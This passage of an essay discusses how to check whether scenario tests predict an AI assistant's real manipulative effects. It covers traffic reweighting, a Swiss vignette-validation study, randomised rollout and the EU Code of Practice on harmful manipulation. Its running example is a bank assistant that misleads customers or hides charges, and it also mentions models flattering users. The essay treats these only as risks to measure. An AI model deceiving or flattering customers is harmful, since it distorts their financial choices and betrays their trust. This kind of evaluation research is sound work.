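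The calculation makes the strong assumption that, within each kind of use, the assistant misleads real customers as often as it misled simulated ones. If the simulated customers were pushier than real ones and the true rate for routine questions is 1%, the total falls from 6.3% to 3.1%, even with the right weights. Dividing the uses more finely can help, for example by separating routine questions with pushback from those without, but each new division needs its own scenarios and an estimate of its share of traffic.

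The rates also change over time. In the Claude feedback data, the potential for distortion rose within the riskiest subjects over a single year, so combining last year's rates with this year's weights would have given too low a figure for the people who left ratings. Testers have no rate for uses they didn't think of. The bank must also decide whether to count conversations or customers. Anthropic's million conversations came down to 639,000 once it kept one per user, so heavy users can dominate a count of conversations. If the bank wants to know how many customers the assistant misleads, it should base the weights on customers.

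### Comparing predictions with behaviour

None of the checks so far measures what people do after the conversation. Social scientists faced the same problem with vignettes, and Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) found an unusually good way to test them in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide by referendum whether individual foreign residents could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and then voted in secret, so the researchers could work out from the results how much attributes such as country of origin affected the vote.

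The researchers then asked survey respondents to decide on invented applicants with the same kinds of attributes. Some respondents read a short prose description (the classic vignette), while others saw a table of attributes (a conjoint design). Some judged one applicant at a time and others compared two. The table with two applicants side by side came closest to the real votes, with the estimated effects of attributes differing from the real ones by about two percentage points on average. Prose descriptions of a single applicant matched the votes less closely. The main sample represented the population that had held the referendums, and a sample of university students matched the votes much more poorly.

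This is the best evidence that choices in constructed situations can predict real ones, and it is a reason not to dismiss scenario tests for being artificial. But the conditions made a match easier to get. The real decision already consisted of reading a short description on paper and marking yes or no, so the survey could copy it almost exactly. The researchers compared how much each attribute affected decisions, and those effects can match even if respondents were more lenient than voters toward every applicant. Also, neither voters nor respondents gave anything up by deciding on a stranger's passport. That would not hold for a test of saving decisions, because real savers have something to lose and panel members with pretend money do not.

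In a comparable study of its assistant, the bank would record a prediction from its scenario trial before launch. It might predict that customers who use the assistant will choose the bond five percentage points more often than those who don't. It would then give the assistant to a random half of its customers and compare the two groups' accounts after three months. If it offered the assistant to everyone at once, a rise in bond sales might only reflect a change in interest rates. The bank should not randomly assign anyone to an assistant that hides charges, so this method can test the honest version of a product and improvements to it, but not the manipulation that scenarios explore.

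One correct prediction would prove little. OpenAI's replay study compared its forecasts with a baseline that assumed nothing would change, and a persuasion forecast should have a similar baseline, such as the effect of the bank's previous assistant. The replay study also shows why the date of a forecast matters. Williams and colleagues found and corrected errors in their comparison figures after they had seen the outcomes. They report all three versions of the result, and the statistical support for replay over selected prompts was weaker after the corrections.

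### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. The chapter describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages. Signatories also commit to evaluations with external validity, which they can support by varying the test environments and documenting how these differ from the real one. They must keep monitoring the model after release.

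These checks can do much of that for the model's own behaviour. A developer can replay real conversations before release, reweight its scenario results, and compare both with usage records after release. Evidence from OpenAI suggests that the developer should expect errors of a factor of two to five, and should not yet trust forecasts about emotional reliance. If it published its forecasts and where they were wrong, a regulator would learn far more than from a list of differences between the test and real use.

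However, the risk is defined by what happens to people, and replay, reweighting and usage counts measure only what is in the transcript. A signatory could show that its evaluation predicts how often the model flatters users and still have no evidence on whether users' beliefs change. Getting that evidence requires experiments with people and a comparison with real behaviour, like the one in the Swiss study.

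The records also leave out the campaigns that the Code describes. A propagandist who wanted to reach a large population would probably write his own instructions and connect to the model through the API. Williams and colleagues excluded API traffic from their ChatGPT forecasts, and Sharma and colleagues studied only consumer conversations and screened out users with malicious aims. Those choices were sensible for studying ordinary use, but a constructed scenario with a dishonest operator is still the more direct test of such campaigns.
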